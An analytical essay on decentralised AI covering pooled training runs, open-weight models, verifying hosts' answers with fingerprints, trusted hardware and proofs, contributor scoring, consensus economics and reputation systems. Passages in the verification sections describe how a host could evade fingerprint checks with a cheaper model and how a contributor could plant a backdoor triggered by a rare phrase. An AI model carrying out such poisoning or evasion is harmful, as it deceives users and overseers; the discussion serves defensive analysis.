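Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, which offers four answers to each question. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2, so Covenant-72B was an advance on earlier attempts. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on exam questions and science, and did somewhat worse on common sense. The comparison is not controlled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in data and training recipes. Covenant AI could use better public datasets than existed when Meta trained Llama 2, and it finished training with a short phase on higher-quality text, which raised some scores and slightly lowered others.

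A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight per token. Covenant-72B therefore took about

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations,

a little over half of Llama 2 70B's 8.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. So open participation over the internet works at a scale that many people doubted, but it produced a model about three years behind the best.

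### How far pooled training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for the leading companies' training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs have fallen behind that trend. By the rule of thumb above, Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience's first run, and the large run that Pluralis Research finished in June 2026 used far less than either. A bigger run may still come, but a year of growth at the old rate would have required a run with about twelve times the compute of Covenant-72B.

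To see how large a network could get, Epoch AI compared AI training with two older projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. The same money spent on AI would buy a site big enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4's training used.

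Epoch AI concludes that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but will probably not catch up with leading companies this decade. It expects them not to trail very far behind, because chips and algorithms keep improving for everybody. Even the Bitcoin comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because if leading training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they passed 3 × 10²⁷ operations at about the end of August 2026.

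Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, was more optimistic, though he works at Pluralis and so has an interest in the answer. He pointed out that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, while the 350,000 processors Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. A network that paid its members could therefore assemble far more computing power than any company. But companies have grown enormously since he wrote, and Epoch AI reports projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by 2030. Bitcoin also pays its miners in an unusually simple way, by issuing them new coins whether or not anybody finds their calculations useful. A training network can issue tokens too, but they will hold their value only if investors expect the models to earn something. And mining machines can only mine, so their owners would have to buy different hardware to train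 models.

A large company can also train AI on widely dispersed computers that are all controlled by one board of directors. It could do this if no single place had enough electricity. Epoch AI worked out how one company could train a single model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power stations with spare capacity. Connecting the sites would take 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The fibre and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

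### Other attempts to train together

Pluralis designed its system for people with far less hardware than Covenant AI required. In local-update training, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Avraham and colleagues split a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, and each participant ran only one. Each batch of text passes through the stages in order, and the corrections pass back in reverse. Sending the uncompressed signal from one stage to the next would have taken several seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis built the model so that this signal always stays within a small set of directions, which allows it to be compressed a hundredfold without loss. Participants running the same stage also averaged 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, to keep their copies similar.

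Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped to train this model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a data centre would have, and the model learned almost as well as in a comparable centralised run. These results are good for home computers, but the run used only 3 × 10²² operations, about one-fifteenth as many as Covenant-72B's training run.

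Pluralis kept more control over the run than Avraham and colleagues suggest when they write that no single entity owned or orchestrated the machines. A program run by Pluralis admitted participants, assigned them to stages, and could exclude them by not renewing their credentials. Only Pluralis's machines ran the first and last stages, and the company had machines in every other stage too. Part of the run probably took place in corporate data centres, since each participant needed eight B200s and Pluralis hosted part of its system in the cloud. Fair Observer nevertheless claims that this run and a 72-billion-parameter run from earlier in 2026 took place entirely outside such centres.

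Splitting the model also lets the network charge for its use and share the income among the people who trained it, provided each participant holds only one piece and nobody can extract the rest. Charging is difficult when anyone can copy a model, but splitting it leaves users with no copy to keep if they have a dispute with the network. In the 2026 run, Pluralis had machines in all seven stages, so the company could have assembled the whole model even if no contributor could.

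In a press release, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained DiLoCoX-107B, a model with 107 billion weights, in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. It called the model the largest decentralised one on record. The company described the underlying research as peer-reviewed, but the site it cited hosts papers without reviewing them. 0G Labs was training the model again in public and promised to release the weights and test results when it finished. Until outsiders can test the model, the claim is weak evidence about capability. The number of weights alone is a poor guide, since Consilience, with 40 billion, scored lower than INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion, on all seven basic tests that Lidin and colleagues ran.

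Institutions could also pool their computers, which would avoid some of the problems of working with anonymous strangers. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 to train frontier open models jointly. Members would keep their data on their own systems, share only model weights, and have the right to make their own versions of the shared model. Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that interest in such projects grew in June, when the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models.

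AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. When the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse. This penalty is much larger than DiLoCo's, possibly because each site trained on its own data. Sarfi and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that everyone's data were similar. The Indian site had better chips and connections than the Australian one, so it finished early and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

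The AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing these disappointing results, which also show how early the project is. It plans a small first model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find enough compute, data and money. Members would contribute from wherever they are, but their work would be merged at a central core. That core is likely to be a chokepoint, much like the hub in federated learning, unless the members govern it jointly.

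Open projects can avoid the communication problem by using one large cluster. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant-72B's. The foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donated the compute. Marin is more open than almost any company's model, but it depends on one donor whose fortune comes from Nvidia.

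### Open-weight models as a shortcut

People who want capable AI under their own control do not have to train it, because companies already publish models far better than Covenant-72B. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60 percent as much. The gap changes with every major release, but on average open models lag closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI.

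Mozilla reaches a similar figure from the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. It finds that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

For open models the length has doubled every 3.9 months, so they have been catching up. These figures cover only models that companies have released or let others test, so the true lag is longer if a company uses a better model internally for months. The lag may also differ between skills, and an average over many tasks could be misleading for hacking in particular.

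Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. With each weight compressed to 4 bits, a 70-billion-weight model fits in 35 gigabytes. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip has up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 400 gigabytes a second, according to Long. The chip has to read every weight once to produce a token, so it could produce at most 11 tokens a second, about as fast as most people read. A model built like Marin's needs 268 gigabytes, too much for the laptop, but reads only about 12 gigabytes per token. Four of Nvidia's older H100 chips would have enough memory for it. A town council or a small company could afford these chips, although most households couldn't.

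Neighbours could also divide a large model between their computers, as Pluralis did for training. Delay would limit them more than bandwidth. Each token has to pass through every stage before the next token can begin, so with seven stages and 40 milliseconds between them, one user would get fewer than four tokens a second. That would be fast enough for sorting documents overnight but frustratingly slow for conversation. It is usually easier for independent operators each to run whole models and compete for customers. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports a claim by the asset manager Grayscale that Chutes, a Bittensor service of this type, had become the leading supplier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. If so, dispersed operators can already run models commercially, although they did not train most of them.

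This route depends on someone continuing to publish model weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders could not reproduce them even with enough chips. Publication also depends on governments. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it, and a large American laboratory resumed publishing them, but either could have decided otherwise.

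If new open models stopped being released, people could keep using the ones they had, but these would quickly fall behind. If closed models kept doubling the length of the tasks they can complete every 5.5 months, the ratio of closed to open task length would grow from 1.74 now to about 8 after one year and 36 after two. Pooled training is currently too small to replace the missing releases. It could do more by improving the last open model than by training a new one from scratch, because reinforcement learning, which follows a model's initial training, suits scattered computers well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Most of the machines only need to download the model's weights, generate attempts and send back the text, and the weights they use can be a few training steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used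 more than 800 machines in this way to improve QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The company returned to a centralised cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

Public institutions could publish models too. A Swiss consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. If a few countries did the same, everyone would depend less on the goodwill of companies, but those countries would have to pay for a new model every year or two.

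### Whether dispersed AI has to match the frontier

Long thinks the best model takes the whole market, because customers can easily switch to a better model and a better model is better at everything. The winner could then spread the cost of training over so many users that it would hardly matter. The AI Alliance reaches a similar conclusion from a political starting point, and its slogan for Tapestry is "performance is the path to sovereignty". An institution that adopts a weaker model out of principle may lose staff, customers or votes to one that doesn't.

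The market has not developed quite as Long expected. Businesses spend most of their AI money on the leading closed models but use open models for about a fifth of their tokens, because many tasks do not need the best model. For those tasks, a lag of four months, or even two years, matters little. The foreign users whom Anthropic had to cut off in June 2026 needed a decent model that nobody could switch off.

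How much capability is enough therefore depends on what people want from dispersed AI. If they want it to dominate the market, Long is right about parity. If they only want to keep a community running outside a centralised system, the open models of 2026 would probably be good enough for several years. Preventing anyone from gaining control is harder, because the opponent's model matters too. In some contests a slightly weaker model may still be enough. For example, a defender who can check his own systems at leisure may hold off an attacker with a somewhat better model.

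The importance of a 4.4-month lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. At the present rate of doubling, a frontier model can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as a model 4.4 months behind it. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the frontier model could manage tasks 21 times as long. Advocates who are content with "good enough" models assume, usually without saying so, that this will not happen or that open models would speed up just as much.

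According to BTC-ECHO, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has called decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the large companies take part in building AI. A network that can train a model of GPT-4's generation without permission also makes it harder for a government to control AI by watching a few data centres, and harder for a company to withdraw AI from everyone at once. All of this would hold even if the network's models were always at least a year behind the best ones.

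## Trust: agreeing and checking work without a central authority

Anyone who uses a model on a stranger's computer wants to know that the answer came from that model. The organisers of a pooled training run want to know that contributors did the training they claim payment for. Trust here means relying on strangers' work with good reason to expect that they did it properly. A company can hire, supervise and sue the people it relies on, but participants in a network without an owner have to agree among themselves on a record of who did what, and then check that the work was good.

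### Agreement among liars

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the problem of agreement with an army surrounding a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The commander and lieutenants represent computers in a network, the order might be the next entry in a ledger, and the traitors are computers that break down or cheat.

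Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose that Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either of them could be lying:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| Lieutenant 2 says he was told | Retreat | Retreat |
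| Lieutenant 1 must | Attack | Do the same as Lieutenant 2 |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, he has told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 must obey for the same reason. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things.

Adding a fourth general solves this. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

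In general, tolerating f liars without signed messages takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so a network of 100 validators can tolerate at most 33 liars. If 3f participants were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f participants, and one traitor among them would control only f parts. The three generals could then cope with a traitor, which is impossible. The number of messages in Lamport and colleagues' method also grows quickly, from 9 for one liar among four participants to 3,609 for three liars among ten. Later methods need far fewer messages.

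Unforgeable signatures remove the limit in theory, because the lieutenants can compare orders and catch a commander who signed two different ones. But the economist Eric Budish notes in *Trust at Scale* (2024) that this works only if participants know one another's signing keys in advance and messages always arrive within a known time. Strangers on the open internet usually cannot count on either. Open networks therefore still depend on honest participants holding a majority, or two-thirds, of the deciding resource. They also need some defence against one person posing as many participants.

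Computers can agree on a record that is false. If a faulty radar reports a missile that does not exist, Lamport and colleagues' method can ensure only that every computer uses the same false report. Similarly, a network that agrees on who ran a model must still check whether they ran it properly.

### Checking a model's answers

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could cheat by substituting a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely to save money, or adding hidden instructions to the user's prompt. The simplest check is to have somebody else run the same model on the same prompt and compare the results, but doing this for every answer would double the cost. Requiring an exact match would also punish some honest hosts, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and these differences can grow over a long answer.

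*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gets round this with fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. For each token, the last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest numbers, with their positions, and compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full lists for those 32 tokens. The checker runs the same model over the finished text and compares its own largest numbers with the fingerprint. Rounding errors mostly affect small numbers, so the largest ones are the most reliable.

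A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of its 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the rest are not close enough. In the tests, at most 28 numbers differed for honest runs on different chips and software, at least 67 for runs with hidden instructions, and at least 125 for runs with a different model. There were no false positives or false negatives.

Checking is also quick because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together, while the host has to generate them one at a time. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run that used TOPLOC, a check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

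A dishonest host can use the same shortcut. It can write the answer with a cheap model, run the expensive model once over the finished text, and submit a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. They also expect it to struggle to detect slightly retrained models and small changes to a prompt, so its perfect score applies only to fairly crude cheating. The checker also needs the model's weights, which rules out most closed models, and the user's prompt, which reduces the user's privacy.

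Trusted hardware can protect that privacy. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a summary of the program it has loaded, and a distant user can check the signature. This adds little computing, but the user has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to machines have also extracted such keys from some processors. This is a serious weakness in a decentralised network, because the machine is in the hands of a stranger who may be dishonest.

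Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on a manufacturer. The host produces a mathematical proof that a particular model turned a particular prompt into a particular answer, and some kinds of proof do this without revealing the weights. But producing these proofs is slow. Ong and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. They were promoting a rival method, though, and their calculation assumes a separate proof for each token. A single proof about the finished text might be much faster, for the same reason that TOPLOC's checks are. Even a quarter of an hour would be too slow for conversation, but it might be acceptable before releasing a large payment.

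| Method | Extra cost | What a successful check shows | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample | One full run for each answer checked | Another computer got a similar result | The checker, who must not be working with the host |
| Fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 8 bytes per token, and a quick run for each answer checked | The right model processed this text, though a cheaper one may have written it | The checker |
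| Trusted hardware | Little computing, but special chips | A genuine chip loaded the stated program | The manufacturer, and whoever has the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | Minutes to days of computing | The stated model produced this answer | Nobody in the network, if the mathematics and software are sound |

For most everyday uses, fingerprints or trusted hardware seem the only affordable choices at present, and neither removes the need to trust someone.

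### How Gauntlet scored Covenant-72B's contributors

Training is harder to check because there may be no single correct result. One approach, called proof of learning, recomputes part of a contributor's work to confirm that they followed instructions exactly. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, wanted contributors to be free to improve on the instructions, for example by using more data. Their system, Gauntlet, therefore measures whether an update helps the model. It works in rounds:

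1. Each contributor trains on data that the system has assigned to them, then uploads an update within a short time window.
2. The validator checks that updates arrived on time and in the right format, and that the contributor's copy of the model is current. Each failure cuts part of the contributor's score by a quarter.
3. For a few randomly chosen contributors, the validator applies a small part of the update to the model and measures how much the loss (the prediction error) falls on random data.
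4. The validator repeats the measurement on the contributor's assigned data. A running average records how often the update helped more there than on the random data.
5. The validator ranks these contributors by their results on random data and updates a long-term rating, much like a chess player's. The final score is this rating multiplied by the average from step 4.

In symbols, the measurement in steps 3 and 4 is

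LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss, θ the current model, Δ the contributor's update, β a small step size and D the data.

Comparing how much an update helps on assigned data and on random data catches people who copy. Suppose the loss is 3.000 before an update. An honest contributor's update might reduce it to 2.994 on random data and 2.990 on their assigned data. A copied update would reduce it to about 2.994 on both, because the copier never trained on their assigned data. Random variation would make the difference between the two positive about as often as negative, so the copier's average difference and final score would stay near zero. In the Covenant-72B run, contributors whose updates helped more on random data than on assigned data received a negative score.

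Payment rises with the square of the score, measured from the lowest score in the group. If ten processors would score 10 together but only 1 each alone, their owner would get a weight of 100 for one joint entry but 10 for ten separate ones. This discourages people from entering many times under different names. It also favours owners of large machines, which is a drawback for a project meant to disperse AI.

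Gauntlet's first live test trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The model scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests, although nobody knows exactly how much data the contributors used. In simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a contributor who processed twice as much data and a lower one to a contributor whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of the much larger Covenant-72B run. The validator left out about three in ten of them, but the figures do not show how many were dishonest and how many were merely poor.

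A single huge update could wreck the model before the validator had time to lower the sender's score, so Gauntlet scales updates to stop any contributor from dominating the average. It has less protection against an update that improves the model on ordinary text while planting a back door triggered by a rare phrase, because the loss would still fall and the attacker would be paid. Lidin and colleagues accept that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest stake also chose the list of top contributors, so the system depended heavily on one party's honesty.

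Networks that split a model between machines need another way to divide the credit, because no participant produces a complete update. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the loss along different routes through the machines to identify machines whose routes have consistently high loss. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, lists as a problem for future research how to work out contributions in real time when some participants are dishonest.

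### When spot checks deter cheating

A network does not have to check everything if cheats lose enough when it catches them. In the INTELLECT-2 run, validators could check a random sample of the work, and hosts did not know which answers would be in it. Suppose that a host puts up a stake S, gains g from cheating on one job, and gets caught with probability p. If caught, it loses the stake and gains nothing. Its expected profit from cheating is

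(1 − p)g − pS,

so cheating does not pay if pS > (1 − p)g, or

S > g(1 − p)/p.

If the network catches 5 percent of cheating and each cheat gains $10, the stake has to exceed $10 × 0.95/0.05 = $190.

| Chance of getting caught | Stake needed to deter a $10 cheat |
|---|---|
| 1% | $990 |
| 5% | $190 |
| 20% | $40 |
| 50% | $10 |

The probability p is the share of jobs checked multiplied by the chance that a check recognises the cheating. If validators check 5 percent of jobs with a test that catches half of all cheats, p is 2.5 percent and the stake has to exceed $390. If the test cannot recognise a trick, p is zero and no stake is large enough. TOPLOC's inability to detect answers from a cheaper model is therefore more serious than its other gaps, since saving money is the most common reason to cheat.

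Checks can also penalise honest hosts by mistake. In Ong and colleagues' comparison, an earlier fingerprint method called SVIP wrongly rejected 3 percent of honest answers. If each job had a 5 percent chance of being checked and a failed check forfeited a $190 stake, an honest host would lose an average of about 29 cents per job (0.05 × 0.03 × $190). That might deter many small hosts from taking part.

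Otherwise, stakes are fairly cheap for honest hosts because they get them back. At 5 percent interest, tying up $190 costs $9.50 a year. But the required stake grows in proportion to the gain from cheating. If falsifying one answer is worth $1 million to somebody, the host needs a stake of more than $19 million. Most people could not afford that, so the network would have to give its most sensitive work to rich hosts.

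### Budish's limit

Confiscating a stake also requires a ledger that the cheat cannot rewrite, because anyone who controls enough of the network to change the ledger can cancel their own punishment. Budish uses three formulas to calculate how much an open network has to spend to prevent this.

Let N be the amount of computing power that honest participants supply, c the cost of one unit for the time it takes to add a block of entries, and R the reward the network pays for each block. Anyone may join, so people keep joining until the reward only just covers their costs:

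Nc = R.

An attacker has to supply A times as much power as the honest participants, where A is greater than 1, for t blocks. If a successful attack is worth V, the network is safe only if the attack costs more than that:

A × t × Nc > V.

Replacing Nc with R gives

R > V/(A × t).

The network therefore has to keep paying rewards in proportion to what an attacker could take, even if nobody attacks. In Budish's main example, based on Bitcoin, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks. A × t is then about 20, so the network has to pay 5 percent of V every ten minutes. Protecting it against a $1 billion theft would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. The attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks it adds, which can make an attack nearly free.

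Police and courts are much cheaper because one police force can protect many banks and the threat of prison deters robbers. Open networks have no such economies of scale, so they must spend ten times as much on security when there is ten times as much to steal.

Slowing the network down so that an attack had to last a week instead of two hours would cut the cost from 5 percent of V per block to 0.09 percent. A training project could perhaps wait a week before making payments final, but someone selling individual answers probably could not.

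The most important reply is that attackers may lose the value of their equipment or stake as well as their running costs. Bitcoin's specialised machines would be nearly worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish calculates that this could make security about 2,500 times cheaper, so protecting against a $1 billion theft would cost roughly $1 billion a year. He thinks this potential loss may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin or Ethereum. But it deters only attackers who want the currency to keep its value. A government trying to destroy a decentralised AI network would want the collapse, and a speculator could profit from it by betting against the currency beforehand.

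Ethereum tries to punish attackers without a collapse. Two-thirds of the stake has to approve each entry, so if the network approves two contradictory entries, at least one-third of the stake (⅔ + ⅔ − 1) must have approved both. The network can identify that stake and confiscate it. Budish and two computer scientists have shown that this can work if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake and messages arrive within a known time. A larger attacker can block the punishment. An attacker with just over a third of the stake can also halt the network by staying silent, which looks the same as a power cut. Ethereum therefore penalises silence slowly, and Budish estimates that halting the network for a day would cost an attacker only 0.09 percent of the honest stake.

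Ordinary law could punish attackers of any size, and Budish expects large networks to need it. His argument is about networks with no legal protection, and few real networks lack it entirely. Users of a network that resists a company can still ask a court to punish fraud. If the network resists its own government, they may have to manage without courts or rely on another country's, and the network will be able to protect much less value.

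### Correct work and honest models

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the host ran the stated model correctly. In one of TOPLOC's tests, Ong and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health. The fingerprints exposed the change every time. But if the developer had trained the model to advertise the supplement, every fingerprint would have matched, because the host would have been running the model it promised.

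A cryptographic proof would have the same limitation, and Gauntlet's scores would not help either. Gauntlet rewards updates that make a model better at predicting its training text, so if that text contains propaganda, it rewards updates that teach the model the propaganda. A network could therefore prevent thousands of hosts from cheating their customers, and one developer could still mislead all of those customers.

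To find out whether a model is honest or serves its users, people have to test how it behaves, preferably in situations its developer did not prepare for. Most users cannot do this themselves, so they need to know which testers, developers and hosts have been reliable in the past.

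## Reputation: identity, records and punishment among strangers

A record of past conduct helps strangers decide whom to rely on. It also gives the person it describes a reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would spoil the record. Game theorists study this second effect with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0.

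In a single game, cheating pays better whatever the other player does. This can change if the players expect to meet again. Suppose that each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, and that each values a payoff in the next round δ times as much as the same payoff now. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if players are impatient or think the game may end soon. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

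3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

The players therefore have to value the next round at least half as much as this one. Even then they may not cooperate, because a player who expects the other to cheat every time does best by cheating too.

Two strangers who will never meet again cannot punish each other, but a reputation system lets later partners do it for them. Suppose that a trader meets a new partner every round and that, once he starts cheating, a share r of his later partners have heard about it and refuse to cooperate. He gets 1 from each of them and 5 from everyone else, an average of 5 − 4r a round. Honesty pays at least as well if

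3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(5 − 4r)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to r × δ ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.9, news of a trader's cheating has to reach at least 56 percent of his later partners. False reports raise that share to 64 percent if a fifth of partners wrongly believe that an honest trader is a cheat, because honesty then earns less.

For reputation to deter cheating, people must be able to recognise a cheat when he comes back, which requires a lasting identity, and most of what they hear about him must be true. He must also have enough future business to lose. A trader who is about to retire, or who can steal more in one deal than he would earn in the rest of his career, has little reason to protect his reputation.

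### The Maghribi traders

Economists often cite the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, as an example of a working reputation system. In the eleventh century, these merchants sent goods across the Mediterranean to agents who sold them in distant ports. A merchant in Egypt could not see what his pepper sold for in Sicily, so an agent could report a low price and keep the difference. The economist Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest mainly because a cheat would lose the business of the whole group, including traders he had never wronged.

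Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that even merchants who had lost nothing would punish a cheat out of self-interest. Hiring a cheat is riskier when nobody else will hire him, because he has less to lose by cheating again. A merchant who expects the others to shun him will therefore shun him too. Greif thinks that merchants in Genoa did not expect this of one another, so only the victim had a reason to punish a cheat, and traders relied more on the law.

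His evidence comes from letters that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In one case, people accused a trader called Abūn ben Sadaqa of embezzling another trader's money. Abūn complained that an old associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into partnership with him. He cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. In another case, people who owed money to an agent in Tunisia stopped paying him when they heard that he had cheated a merchant in Egypt. The money they owed him worked much like the stakes that some networks confiscate from cheats.

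Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of traders existed, and that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They still give reputation some role, accepting that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally.

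Greif replied by going through their sources. He found at most four disputes over agents' conduct that Maghribi traders had taken to a Jewish court, and none taken to a Muslim one. In the main collection of 745 documents, no more than six court records concern such disputes. By contrast, about 15 percent of the text of the merchants' letters is about how other traders behaved. The traders also hired few outsiders, who would have cared less about their reputation in the group. Greif counted between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 agents and partners.

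These numbers show that traders rarely sued their agents, but agents may still have feared the courts. As Greif acknowledges, courts that everyone feared would also have few cases. Edwards and Ogilvie add that records of Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue, though Greif points out that many Arabic legal documents ended up there. His best evidence is that the courts were slow and weak. The Jewish court did not award damages or charge interest on late payments, and one trader waited about ten years before pursuing a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money.

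Greif seems to be right that reputation was the main deterrent to cheating, but he accepts that courts made cheating public and helped to settle what counted as cheating. The traders also had advantages that a network of anonymous computers would lack. They knew one another by family and birthplace, so a cheat could not return under a new identity. And 71 percent of those who appear repeatedly in the records were both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in Genoa, so others could usually withhold a cheat's goods or the money they owed him. Greif notes that the few disputes that reached court seem to have arisen where cheating was unusually profitable.

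### New names and false ones

On the internet a cheat can come back under a new name within seconds. In the game above, a trader in good standing who values each round at 0.9 times the one before can expect 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 from honest dealing. If people trust newcomers, he can instead cheat for 5, leave his bad record behind by changing his name, and start again with the same prospects, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32.

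Friedman and Resnick show in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people can still cooperate if newcomers have to accept poor treatment at first. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate for one round with a partner who cheats him, and so gets 0. Cheating and coming back is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 30 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from staying honest. But every honest newcomer also loses a round's income. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better when players can change their names and occasionally make mistakes.

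A network could charge for names instead. In this example a fee of about 2.2 would be enough, but a fee that deters a rich cheat might keep out honest users who are poor. Friedman and Resnick also consider free names that people cannot replace, but someone would have to make sure that nobody got two.

A cheat can also use many names at once, which is the Sybil attack defined earlier. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that everyone has similar resources. A network could require every account to finish a hard calculation within the same minute, so that one computer could not answer for two accounts. But a company with 10,000 processors could pass for 10,000 households with one each.

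*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that about half the published papers either recommended certification or offered no solution, and that Douceur himself gave no method for making sure each person got only one certificate. Uber avoids the problem because one company decides who may have an account. A network without an owner has to let in some false accounts and limit the harm they can do.

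### A ring of fake accounts

EigenTrust, which researchers at Stanford designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, tries to do this by giving more weight to ratings from accounts that others trust. Each account divides its ratings among the accounts it has dealt with. The scores t then satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap,

where C is the table of ratings, p lists the accounts that start with some trust, and a is the share of trust that always comes from this starting list. In other words, trust flows from account to account along the ratings, and a fixed share returns to the starting accounts at every step.

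Take four traders and let a be 0.2. Ann divides her ratings equally between Ben and Cara, and Ben divides his equally between Ann and Cara. Cara gives 40 percent each to Ann and Ben, and 20 percent to Dan, who once did a good job for her. Dan divides his equally between Ann and Ben. Dan then creates some fake accounts, gives all his ratings to them, and has them give all theirs to him. His share of the network's trust depends heavily on the starting list:

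| Dan's fake accounts | Every account starts with equal trust | Only Ann and Ben start with trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% |
| 6 | 36% | 10% |
| 600 | 44% | 10% |

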